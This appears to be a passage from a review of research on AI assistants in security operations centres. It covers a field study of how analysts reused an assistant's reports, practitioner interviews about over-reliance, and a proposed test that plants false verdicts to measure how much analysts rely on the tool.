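*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how analysts use a tool after months of practice, which experiments can't show. Two researchers worked as analysts for about 14 months in the SOC of a large American university, where most of the analysts were students. They built an AI assistant that searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. Experienced analysts could use it on real alerts during the last four months.

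In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused the assistant's output in the report that closed the case. Banstola and colleagues attribute this mainly to how easily analysts could check the work. The assistant presented its evidence in the analysts' own format, and a later version added a screenshot of each lookup. Analysts could also edit its instructions to match how they investigated. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per case, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

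A reuse rate of 90% could mean the assistant was nearly always right, analysts checked it well, or they had stopped checking. The study can't distinguish these, because the researchers planted no mistakes and controlled experiments weren't feasible in a working SOC. They also found that analysts who had done more to shape the assistant were more comfortable trusting it. That could be a risk if an analyst's instructions make the assistant repeat the analyst's blind spots.

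Practitioners also worry about over-reliance. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between January 2025 and April 2026 with 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. As they hand more work to language models, their concern is moving from false alarms to missed attacks. Most valued the models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They were still willing to adopt the models, partly because they felt competition left them little choice. The interviewers had given participants a list of five risks that included over-reliance, so the interviews may overstate how often practitioners would raise it unprompted. However, the concern matches Bono's results, where the clear harm came from attacks the agent had wrongly cleared.

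A SOC can use its own solved cases to check whether analysts rely too much on the tool. Each month, a manager could add a few old attacks to the queue with a false "not malicious" verdict, and give the same cases to other analysts without a verdict. If the analysts who see the false verdict miss many more of the attacks, they are relying on the tool too much. The manager would have to tell the team about the tests in advance, and reveal each one before anyone acted on it.
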